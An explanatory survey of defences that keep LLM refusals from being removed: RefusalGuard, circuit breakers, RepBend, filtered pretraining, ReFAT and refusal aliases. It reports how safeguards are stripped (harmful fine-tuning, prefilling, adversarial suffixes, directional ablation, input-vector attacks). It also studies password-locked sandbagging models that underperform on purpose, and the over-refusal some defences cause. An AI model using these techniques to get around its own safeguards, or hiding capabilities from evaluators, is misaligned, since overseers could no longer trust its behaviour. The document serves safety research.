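LoReFT did better than LoRA on eight commonsense tests, averaging 80.2% against 74.7% for LLaMA 7B. On arithmetic it did worse, by 4.3 points for the 7B model and 1.5 points for the 13B model. The ReFT paper suggests that an edit to the prompt's hidden states may lose influence as the answer gets longer.

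Unlike a LoRA addition, a LoReFT edit can't be merged into the model's weights, so the software has to apply it whenever the model reads a prompt. This adds a small delay, about 0.05 seconds for a rank-8 edit at ten layers. Because the edit leaves the original model unchanged, whoever runs the model can switch it off.

### The training data decides what an edit does

The same LoReFT formula can strengthen a safeguard or remove it, depending on the training examples. One experiment in *ReFT* edited Llama-2 Chat to imitate GOODY-2, a parody chatbot that refuses almost every question on ethical grounds. The edit consisted of 32,772 numbers, trained in less than 30 seconds on five of GOODY-2's answers to questions such as why the sky is blue. Asked whether people find poodles or doodles cuter, the edited model warned against swaying opinions and declined to choose. However, the evidence is only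 a few sample answers, and the unedited model had also avoided choosing. *Badllama 3* (2024) used ReFT to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.

In the ReFT paper, a trained rank-one edit of only 4,097 numbers, applied to a single token, made LLaMA 7B reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. With random tokens in place of the book, the limit was about 128. The model had very likely seen the book in pretraining, so most of the text probably came from the model rather than the edit. Similarly, a few examples may be enough to undo refusal because a safety-trained model usually still has the knowledge it declines to share.

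### When an edit can replace a weight update

Fine-tuning changes weights and ReFT changes hidden states, but *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes both with one equation. A linear part of the model computes Mh + c from its input h, where M is a weight matrix and c is a constant vector. LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to M, and a steering vector has the same effect as a change to c. Both shift the output by a vector, which depends on the input for LoRA and is constant for steering.

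The methods also had similar drawbacks. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of fine-tuned weights, LoRA additions and steering vectors in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. Increasing the strength made the model favour answers that expressed the target concept, until the effect levelled off. It also made coherent, relevant answers less likely, whichever method they used.

A LoReFT edit adds two terms to the hidden state h, a low-rank matrix times h and a constant vector. Unlike LoRA, it acts only on selected tokens. A permanent change to the weights affects every token, so it can't reproduce a LoReFT edit exactly.

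Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked the reverse question in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*: when can an edit to hidden states reproduce a weight update? Their answer is a first-order approximation, so it ignores terms that shrink with the square of the change. The MLP in most current models has two matrices that process its input and a third, D, that turns an intermediate vector m into the output. A small change to either of the first two shifts the output in the same form as a small edit to the MLP's input. A change ΔD to the third shifts the output by ΔD m, but an edit to the input produces no matching term.

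An edit made after the MLP can supply the missing term. An edit at the end of the layer also covers the attention output and the state carried over from earlier layers. In a small Llama model, the MLP accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of the layer's output, so Adila and colleagues place a low-rank edit at the end of every layer. LoReFT already edits the same place, but its users choose the layers by trial and error and keep the rows of R orthogonal. The new method drops the orthogonality constraint.

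The new method's average score on six reasoning and reading tasks was within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, and it trained about 0.04% as many numbers as the model has parameters. The table shows the average difference for three of the four models.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT | End-of-layer edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
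| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as the new edits. It did better than they did on Qwen3 4B, so the claim that the new edits consistently outperform LoRA is too strong.

Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the equivalence fails when the changes are large. It can also fail because of how a layer adds its parts together. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise, so the layer turns 2 into 4 and leaves −2 as it is. Halving the weights that produce F changes the 4 to 3 and leaves the −2 alone. A linear edit to the layer's output can't do that, because it multiplies both results by the same factor. It can double them to 8 and −4, which no rescaling of F can do because F(−2) is 0. Training both kinds of change together allows either result. Adila and colleagues report gains of up to 3.8% from doing so,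 after forcing the two kinds of change to learn different things.

None of these tests measured refusal. But if edits to hidden states can match fine-tuning on useful tasks, freezing the weights alone is unlikely to protect a safeguard.

### How fine-tuning damages refusal

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tested this on Llama-3.1 8B with ten harmful training examples. Both LoRA and plain ReFT quickly weakened the model's refusals. To find out what had changed inside the model, they measured its hidden states against a refusal subspace spanned by a few directions, whereas Arditi and colleagues used a single direction. Strictly, they used a cone, which contains only the sums of non-negative multiples of those directions.

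Let B be the matrix whose k columns are the refusal directions of the original model. The matrix P = BBᵀ then keeps the part of any vector that lies in the refusal subspace and removes the rest. Asif and Amiri define these measures for harmful prompts:

- Alignment is the length of Ph divided by the length of h. Projected magnitude is the length of Ph alone.
- Drift compares the original directions B₀ with directions Bₜ extracted again after t steps of training. It equals 1 − (1/k) × the sum of the singular values of B₀ᵀBₜ. With one direction, this is 1 minus the size of the dot product, so it is 0 if the direction hasn't moved and 1 if it has turned through a right angle.
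- Interference is the length of PΔh divided by the length of Δh, where Δh is the change that the next training step would make to the hidden state. It shows how much of the update falls inside the refusal subspace.

They tracked Llama-3.1 8B over 1,000 training steps, with and without the RefusalGuard penalty.

| Measure | Before training | After plain ReFT | After RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
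| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Projected magnitude (relative) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| ASR | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Plain ReFT also made the hidden states less evenly spread across the subspace's four coordinates. The largest coordinate's share of the total grew from 31% to 53%, compared with 35% under RefusalGuard. Asif and Amiri argue that a state concentrated in one coordinate is easier to push out of the refusal region. An earlier paper, *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), also found that the refusal direction drifts during instruction tuning, and reduced the resulting harm by constraining the drift.

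The starting alignment of 0.91 is surprisingly high. It means that about 83% of the squared length of an average harmful prompt's hidden state lies in the refusal subspace, which seems to have only four of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The subspace may therefore contain much that harmful and harmless prompts have in common, so protecting it could restrict more than refusal.

### The penalty

RefusalGuard trains ordinary LoReFT edits but adds a term to the training loss:

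total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

The average is over the training examples and edited tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only the part of an edit inside the refusal subspace adds to the loss. If the subspace is spanned by r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), an edit of (1.5, 2, 0) lies entirely within it and contributes 2.5² = 6.25 to the average. An edit of (0.8, −0.6, 2) is at right angles to r and contributes nothing, so training can use edits like it to learn the task. The subspace is computed from the original model and stays fixed, because otherwise it could drift.

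The penalty has two gaps. First, it measures edits on the training data, which might be entirely about mathematics, and not on harmful prompts. If the learned directions in R lie outside the refusal subspace, no prompt can produce an edit inside it, but a soft penalty doesn't guarantee that. Second, the penalty covers only the edit's direct effect. A change outside the subspace can still alter what later layers compute, and those layers might then add less along the refusal directions.

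Varying λ gives the best evidence that the penalty works despite these gaps. With λ at zero, which is plain ReFT, the ASR was 41% and the usefulness score was 0.781. At 0.1 they were 12% and 0.772, and at 0.5 they were 7% and 0.749. Most of the safety gain therefore came with a drop of only 0.009 in usefulness. Penalizing a random subspace of the same size would be a helpful control, since it would show whether the refusal directions matter or whether any restriction on the edits would work as well.

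### Results after harmful and harmless training

In the main experiment, Asif and Amiri trained each model on ten harmful examples, then tested it on the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, AdvBench and DirectHarm4. They compared RefusalGuard with LoRA and with circuit breakers and RepBend, two defences that train a model to disrupt harmful hidden states. The table gives the range of ASRs across the three test sets and the accuracy on GSM8K, both as percentages.

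| Method | ASR, Gemma-2 9B | ASR, Llama-3.1 8B | GSM8K, Gemma-2 9B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 67.5–74.0 | 69.0–75.0 | 70.5 | 76.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 24.5–30.0 | 21.5–27.0 | 67.5 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 13.0–17.5 | 10.5–14.5 | 65.0 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 1.3–3.0 | 0.9–2.0 | 60.4 | 67.0 |

Three other models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, gave similar results. The highest ASR for RefusalGuard was 6.7%, for Gemma-2 2B on DirectHarm4.

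RefusalGuard was the safest method but also the least accurate. It scored 9 to 10 points below LoRA on GSM8K and 6 to 7 points below it on the other two capability tests. The cause is unclear. Ten harmful examples teach no arithmetic, so training on them should have done little to raise LoRA's scores, and RefusalGuard's penalty, which keeps hidden states near their original values, should help preserve existing skills. Asif and Amiri don't report the models' accuracy before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much each method reduced it.

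Training on harmless data is more common, and RefusalGuard looks better in this case. The next table compares it with LoRA after training on school mathematics (GSM8K), medical questions (MedQA) and general instructions (OpenOrca). Accuracy is measured on the task the model was learning.

| Model and training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
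| Gemma-2 2B, GSM8K | 39.0–46.0 | 5.0–7.0 | 78.0 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, GSM8K | 34.0–39.0 | 3.5–5.0 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MedQA | 33.0–38.0 | 4.0–5.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5 | 4.8–5.5 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

A developer who only wants a better medical assistant could therefore end up with a model that answers a third of harmful requests. Preventing most of those answers seems worth losing about two points of accuracy.

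### Reasons for caution about the figures

Besides the ASR, Asif and Amiri report the share of answers that received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harmfulness, and this score is much less favourable to RefusalGuard. After LoRA training on harmful examples, the share was 66% to 69% for the two models in the main comparison, close to the ASR. After RefusalGuard it was 21% to 35%, even though the same tests recorded refusals on at least 97% of requests.

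An answer shouldn't be both a refusal and severely harmful. Perhaps the topic of the request affected the harmfulness judge's scores, or some answers may have opened with a refusal and then complied, which is known to mislead automated judges. By this second score, RefusalGuard still did far better than LoRA, but its lead over the other defences mostly disappears. On DirectHarm4 it did worse than RepBend with both models, at 35% against 28% for Gemma-2 9B and 33% against 26.5% for Llama-3.1 8B.

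The ASRs are also hard to reconcile. Llama-3.1 8B started at 7% in the 1,000-step run and ended at 12% with the penalty. After RefusalGuard training on ten harmful examples, it scored between 0.9% and 2.0%, which would make it safer than before fine-tuning. It also scored lower after those harmful examples than after harmless mathematics. Differences in the test prompts or the length of training might explain this. Until someone repeats the experiments, the large gap between LoRA and RefusalGuard is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

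*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) questions more broadly whether refusal occupies a subspace of its own. In five Llama and Qwen models, the researchers found the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights, then examined how later fine-tuning moved along them. Useful updates from mathematics training overlapped with these directions about as much as harmful updates from unsafe examples did.

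Ponkshe and colleagues then trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay along the main safety directions. Harmfulness fell, but mathematical ability also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random directions. In a separate test, the hidden states for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with those for harmless mathematics problems. They conclude that defences based on subspaces will reduce usefulness along with harm.

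The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible with the evidence for a refusal direction, because they compared the directions along which weights or hidden states vary most, and a direction can control refusal without being one of those. Asif and Amiri instead derive their directions from what mediates refusal in the original model. But the objection from Ponkshe and colleagues does count against the assumption that a penalty on the refusal subspace leaves task learning untouched. RefusalGuard's loss of accuracy and the large share of each hidden state that lies in its subspace are both consistent with this objection.

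### Whom the penalty protects

RefusalGuard works only if the person running the training includes the penalty. It suits a company that adapts a model to its own needs and doesn't want to weaken the safeguards by accident, and a fine-tuning service, because the provider controls the training. The experiment with ten harmful examples resembles an attack by a customer who uploads malicious data to such a service. It doesn't cover a customer who knows about the penalty and designs the data to get around it.

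The penalty comes too late for a model that has already lost some of its refusals, but it may still be possible to repair the model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes writing the original model's refusal direction back into the fine-tuned model's weights. In a Llama-2 7B chat model trained on medical data, this reduced the success rate of an adversarial-suffix attack from 31% to 4%, although the attack success rate on one of three other tests rose from 1.4% to 2.8%. This repair also depends on the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

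Someone who downloads an open-weight model to misuse it can set λ to zero, use LoRA instead, or skip training and ablate the refusal direction. The penalty changes nothing in the published weights that would make any of these harder. A defence against such misuse has to be built into the model before its release.

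## Training a model to disrupt harmful representations

Ordinary refusal training builds a safeguard into a model before its release, but it mostly affects how the model begins its answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3 8B complied with 12.4% of harmful requests from HarmBench. When they also wrote the first words of a compliant answer for it, a technique called prefilling, it complied with 84.9%.

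Circuit breaking instead targets the harmful answer itself. It changes the hidden states the model computes while processing harmful text, so that later layers can't use them to continue it. The answer should then break off or become incoherent, whatever the prompt, even if the model has already begun to comply.

### How circuit breaking works

The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. The retain set contains text the model should keep handling as before: ordinary conversations, harmless questions from XSTest that sound alarming and, for Llama-3, examples of refusals. Leaving out the refusals made the model more robust but less capable.

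For models that already refuse well, Zou and colleagues also deleted the request from some training examples and kept only the harmful answer. A harmful request puts such a model into the states that lead to a refusal, but the training needs the states that accompany a harmful answer.

The original model stays frozen, and a copy of it receives a trainable LoRA addition. At every step, both versions read the same text. Let h be the original's hidden state and h′ the copy's. On harmful text, the loss is

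rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The copy starts out identical to the original, so the loss starts at 1, and it reaches 0 once the copy's state has turned through a right angle. Taking the maximum with zero removes any incentive to turn it further. On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two states:

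retain loss = ‖h − h′‖

Training minimises a weighted sum of the rerouting loss and the retain loss. Over the run, the rerouting weight falls from α to α/2, while the retain weight rises from 0 to α/2. Early steps therefore mostly disrupt harmful states, and by the end, preserving harmless states has equal weight.

Circuit breaking compares the model's new internal state on each harmful passage with its original state on the same passage, so it doesn't use a single direction shared by all harmful requests, as directional ablation does. The loss doesn't specify where the new state should point. Zou and colleagues tried pulling all harmful states towards one fixed random vector, but the training failed to converge.

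They also examined the edited Llama-3's internal states while it read the prefilled opening of a harmful answer. Starting at layer 10, the earlier of the two layers used in training, these states diverged sharply from the original model's before the edited model had written anything itself. In a similar test on Mistral 7B, one prompt triggered the disruption only after the model had started writing.

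### Results on two models

The table shows the ASR on HarmBench requests, in per cent, before and after circuit breaking. The average covers ten tests, four of which are not in the table.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 → 4.9 | 12.4 → 1.2 |
| Adversarial suffix | 88.7 → 11.2 | 44.5 → 2.5 |
| Prompts refined by another model | 69.5 → 23.3 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 → 4.9 | 84.9 → 3.3 |
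| Altered input vectors | 92.1 → 15.7 | 80.4 → 9.6 |
| Steering against refusal | 73.7 → 6.2 | 91.2 → 8.7 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 → 9.8 | 38.1 → 3.8 |

The prefilling results best support the idea behind the method, because prefilling skips the point at which an ordinary model would refuse. The last test before the average alters the hidden states along directions associated with refusal. Other researchers have since designed defences specifically against this edit.

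Circuit breaking hardly changed capability. On MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers out of ten, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama-3 from 8.05 to 8.00. Average scores on six knowledge and reasoning tests fell by at most half a point. A Mistral model trained directly against adversarial suffixes had a higher average ASR, 31.7%, and a lower MT-Bench score, 6.00. Circuit breaking increased over-refusal on real user conversations, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3.

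The protection also depends on which harms the training covers. Zou and colleagues split the circuit breaker set into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted requests from its own category well, but models trained on a narrow category, such as cybercrime, were less resistant to requests from the other categories than models trained on a broad one.

A simpler method came fairly close to these results. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the model's hidden states during an answer and stop the answer if it detected harmful content. Over five tests, the average attack success rate was 14.3% for Mistral and 6.8% for Llama-3, compared with 11.2% and 3.1% for circuit breaking. None of the attacks in this comparison were designed to fool the classifier. The classifier also protects only hosted models, because anyone who has the weights can run the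 model without it.

### RepBend

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, built a training loss from the kind of subtraction that produces a steering vector. Their method, RepBend, also compares a frozen original with a copy that has a LoRA addition:

v_safe = h′ − h on safe text

v_unsafe = h′ − h on unsafe text

The safe text includes refusals of harmful requests. The full loss has four terms:

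loss = ½‖v_safe‖ − α‖v_unsafe‖ − β × similarity + γ × divergence

Minimising the first two terms keeps the copy close to the original on safe text and moves it away on unsafe text. "Similarity" is the average cosine similarity between the copy's states for different harmful requests. Raising it should make the copy refuse consistently instead of producing random text. "Divergence" measures how much the copy's next-token probabilities on safe prompts differ from the original's.

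The method only loosely resembles steering. Each difference is between two models' representations of the same text, whereas a steering vector is the difference between one model's representations of different texts. The finished model also contains no separate vector that someone could switch off.

RepBend and circuit breaking measure disruption differently. Suppose the original model's state on a harmful passage is (2, 1, 3). The table shows how each method scores four possible new states.

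| New state | Cosine with the original | Rerouting loss | Length of v_unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 6) | 1 | 1 | 3.74 |
| (1, −2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4.36 |
| (−2, −1, −3) | −1 | 0 | 7.48 |

Doubling the state's length leaves the rerouting loss unchanged but counts as an improvement under RepBend. The rerouting loss also stops at zero, while RepBend's second term can keep improving without limit. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that this can send the loss towards minus infinity, so the developer has to choose carefully when to stop training. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that RepBend can be sensitive to how its loss terms are weighted.

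Simko and colleagues add that neither loss explicitly separates the new harmful states from the new harmless ones. Their method does, and it also trains the model against simulated attacks on its hidden states. They report that it reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama-3 8B's input vectors from 29% to 5%.

Yousefpour and colleagues tested RepBend against eight kinds of jailbreak, five that use only prompts and three that use some access to the model's internals. The next table compares RepBend with the circuit-breaker models that Zou and colleagues released. The harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak and resemble jailbreaks in form. Capability is the average score on eight tests, and the other figures are percentages.

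| Model | Average ASR | Harmless prompts answered | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 60.6 | 100.0 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 11.7 | 82.0 | 58.9 |
| Mistral 7B, RepBend | 3.2 | 93.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3 8B, original | 34.0 | 92.0 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers | 8.0 | 52.4 | 66.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, RepBend | 3.1 | 89.2 | 65.9 |

RepBend had the lowest ASR but reduced capability slightly more, 1.5 points for Mistral and 1.2 for Llama-3. The released Llama-3 circuit-breaker model answered only 52.4% of these harmless prompts, far fewer than the tests by Zou and colleagues had suggested. The problem doesn't show up on XSTest, where the model scored as well as the original, but its training had included XSTest questions.

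The training data probably explains much of this difference, since Yousefpour and colleagues trained RepBend partly on WildJailbreak. When they retrained circuit breakers in their own setup, the Llama-3 version answered 89.2% of the harmless prompts, the same as RepBend, and had an ASR of 8.6%. RepBend was therefore still safer, but it no longer had an advantage in over-refusal. RepBend increased over-refusal more in a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, which answered 98.8% of the harmless prompts before training and 82.8% after.

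Yousefpour and colleagues tested what a RepBend model does after it has begun to comply by forcing the Llama-3 version to start writing a deceptive email. The model continued with random tokens, each predicted with low confidence.

### Stronger prompts and attacks on internal states

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) was the first published retest, and it appeared within weeks. It applied a stronger attack on the input vectors, which requires white-box access, to both released models and reached an ASR of 100%, where Zou and colleagues had measured 15.7% and 9.6%. Part of the increase came from judging several answers to each request; without that change, the rates were 57.2% for Mistral and 51.7% for Llama-3. The same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary chat models, so circuit breaking had provided no measurable protection against it.

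Attacks that use only text have also succeeded. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one. None proved robust, and attack success rates were above 90% for most of them.

A high attack success rate can still overstate what an attacker gains. Simko and colleagues describe a strong prompt attack on circuit-breaker models that often succeeded according to the HarmBench classifier, but many of the answers later began to stutter and were mostly unusable. Circuit-breaker training is meant to cause this breakdown, and a judge that only checks whether an answer is harmful can miss it.

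### Fine-tuning and filtered pretraining data

Circuit breaking can also suppress knowledge of a subject. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) compared eight ways of making Llama-3 8B lose its knowledge of dual-use biology, and circuit breaking had the best overall result. The model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, fell from 70% to 26%, while its MMLU score fell only from 64% to 61%.

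The strongest prompt-based attack brought accuracy back to only 28%, while the strongest attack on the weights or hidden states brought it back to 66%. Che and colleagues found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading methods of this kind. One of the eight models kept accuracy at or below 36% under every attack, but it could barely write fluent text.

RepBend has the same weakness. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a model trained with it relearns harmful content when fine-tuned on unsafe data. In Asif and Amiri's comparison with RefusalGuard, ten harmful examples were enough to weaken both defences. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for open-weight models, reports that current defences added during alignment training largely fail under systematic tests of this sort.

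A developer can instead keep harmful knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first removed documents related to biological threats from some models' training data. The strictest filter discarded 8.4% of the main training documents, and the filtered models showed no clear loss of ability outside biology.

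O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted throughout. By the researchers' estimate, this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after pretraining had withstood. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, and the two approaches turned out to fail in different places:

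| Test | Circuit breaking | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on text about biological threats | Fails early | Resists for up to 10,000 steps |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Fails quickly | Unaffected |
| Answer included in the prompt | Resists | Fails |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Harmless fine-tuning therefore weakens circuit breaking, just as it weakens ordinary refusal. The third row follows from the fact that a filtered model lacks certain facts but can still read them in a document, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the facts come from. Combining the two methods gave better protection against several attacks, but not against an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied answer.

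O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is a modest amount of training in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run more, but the researchers expect good training data to be harder to obtain. They note that WMDP, which includes only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also works only when a harmful answer requires precise facts found in a small share of documents. Writing a threatening message requires no such facts, and in additional tests by O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on data with toxic text filtered out didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering therefore can't replace refusal training or circuit breaking for much of what HarmBench covers.

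*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the fine-tuning result itself. The same model can be written with different weights that compute the same outputs but respond differently to training. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote the Deep Ignorance models in this way and fine-tuned them for 293 steps. The filtered model's accuracy on the training examples rose to 69.3%, level with the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rewriting, the filtered model reached 58.5%. A different rewriting removed no knowledge from the unfiltered model but made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

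Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance once this effect is taken into account. Their experiments show something narrower, that the number of fine-tuning steps partly reflects how the weights are written. On questions outside the training examples, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%, so some of the gap may have remained, although three runs of each are too few to be sure. The runs were also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*. The paper's mathematical argument shows that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

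*DETER* (2026) examines whether a developer can use the text that a filter would discard to pretrain a model that is harder to fine-tune on the subject of that text.

### Evidence that the capability remains

Fixed edits to hidden states have been much less successful against circuit breaking than fine-tuning has. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) studies models trained to hide an ability by answering multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contained a password. The aim was to recover the ability without the password, as a safety evaluator might need to.

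Their edit, called grafting, sets the component of a hidden state along a chosen direction to the value it typically has when the password is present. In LoReFT's formula, this is the case where w is zero and b is a constant. They measured success as

recovery = (accuracy after the edit − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with the password − locked accuracy)

Across eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery ranged from 94% to 101%. Le and colleagues then added circuit breaking to one of the locked models. The same edit, which had recovered 99% of the gap before, now recovered −11%, meaning the model did slightly worse than with no edit.

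Le and colleagues attribute the failure to the circuit breaker acting again each time the model runs, so later layers disrupt whatever an earlier edit restored. As evidence, they fitted a more complex fixed edit that closely reproduced the unlocked hidden states, including their component along the important direction, but it recovered no more than 2%.

The result has limits. Fine-tuning also recovered at most 19% in this model, although it easily defeated circuit breaking in studies by Che and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues. The type or amount of fine-tuning may explain the difference, or this model may have been unusually resistant. On a circuit-breaker model released by another team, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at the choice of answer. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent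 answers.

The hidden ability remained in Le and colleagues' own model. With circuit breaking in place, adding the password brought accuracy to within four percentage points of its original level. They also note that removing the circuit breaker restored the plain password lock, but this is weaker evidence, because removing a LoRA addition always restores the earlier weights.

The biology experiments also indicate that circuit breaking made the knowledge hard to use without removing it from the weights. The circuit-broken models regained the facts within sixteen steps of fine-tuning, which is too few to teach a model a large body of facts, so they must have kept most of them. The filtered models, which had never learned those facts, took far longer to acquire them under ordinary fine-tuning.

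## Making refusal survive the removal of its direction

Circuit breaking targets the harmful answer and is not meant to change how the model refuses. Other researchers have tried to protect refusal itself from directional ablation. They train the model to refuse without the refusal direction, give it backup pathways, disguise the direction, or shrink the difference in average activations that an attacker would use to calculate it.

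### Training with the direction removed

Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix suppressed the refusal direction in one small model. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of jailbreak on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. All four pushed the hidden states of harmful requests away from refusal along this direction, far more than chance would produce. When the team reset the component along the direction to its average value for harmful requests without a jailbreak, the attacks succeeded much less often.

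Ablation could therefore stand in for jailbreaks during training. In ordinary adversarial training, a developer searches for inputs that defeat the model and trains it to resist them, which takes a lot of computing. Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, skips the search. It teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and removes the refusal direction from the hidden states for a random share p of them:

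loss = p × refusal loss with the direction removed + (1 − p) × refusal loss with it present + loss on harmless requests

The refusal loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the correct refusal. The refusal direction shifts as the weights change, so training recalculates it every four steps. The finished model runs with the direction left in place.

The table shows the ASR under directional ablation, in per cent, averaged over three automated judges. "Refusal training" uses the same examples as ReFAT but never removes the direction.

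| Model | No defence | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 18.8 |

For Llama-3 and Mistral, most of the gain therefore comes from removing the direction during training. For Gemma, the extra examples alone account for about two thirds of the gain. ReFAT also helped against adversarial prompts. On Gemma, for example, it cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 61.4% to 11.6%. MMLU scores changed by less than a point, but the share of harmless XSTest questions that Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

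Some of the suffixes that still worked made Llama-3 answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal direction from standard English instructions, and they suspect it missed what the model uses in other kinds of language.

Later methods also remove the direction at random during training. According to Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, one of them cut attack success by about 95%. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for removing refusal by editing the weights.)

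### Adding backup pathways

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving the Safety Barrier*, start from a different attack, which disables individual neurons in the MLPs. They identify neurons that respond much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, switch them off, and collect the requests the model now answers but previously refused. They then train the model to prefer its original refusals, while freezing the parameters tied to those neurons. Freezing them prevents the training from strengthening the old pathway, so the model has to learn to refuse through other parameters.

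The defence works well against the attack it was designed for. With the neurons disabled, an undefended Qwen2.5 7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests, while the defended version answered 26. Li and colleagues located the target neurons again in each defended model, so the attack did not target neurons that no longer mattered.

The defence did far less against an ablation attack that its training had not included. On Qwen2.5 7B, that attack succeeded on 291 requests with the defence and 299 without it. On Llama-3.2 3B, the defence helped more, reducing the number of successful attacks from 133 to 37. If the attack removes a direction in the residual stream, the Qwen result may be because every layer writes into the same stream. Several pathways can then add to one refusal direction, and removing that direction disables them together.

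An attacker can also disable the backup neurons. In a Qwen model that reads images, disabling the original neurons let 81 of 313 harmful requests through the defence, and disabling the backups as well raised the number to 169.

Refusal can also be spread over the words of the answer. A separate fine-tuning defence by Abu Shairah and colleagues does this by teaching models to give longer refusals. Young reports that after ablation, refusal fell by at most 10% in models with this defence, compared with 70% to 80% in undefended models.

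### Disguising the direction

Even a model that depends on one direction would be safer if an opponent couldn't find it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, tries to hide the direction by editing the weights, without any training. The first step changes the matrices that write to the residual stream. With a single refusal direction r and a small random vector a, the alias, the edit is

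new output = old output + (r · old output)(a − r)

If r is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the old output is (2, 1, 3) and the alias is (0, 0, 0.1), then the component along r is 2 and the new output is (0.8, −0.6, 3.2). With an alias of zero, the edit would be plain directional ablation. The defender in effect ablates the direction first and puts a small vector in its place, which here adds 0.2 to the third coordinate.

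The second step adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that they give the same outputs for the altered vectors as they did for the originals. The model should then refuse as before, but the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts should no longer point clearly to r.

Truong measured refusal with a score that can be negative, so it isn't a percentage. A higher score means a stronger tendency to refuse. The table shows each result without and with the aliases.

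| Measure | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
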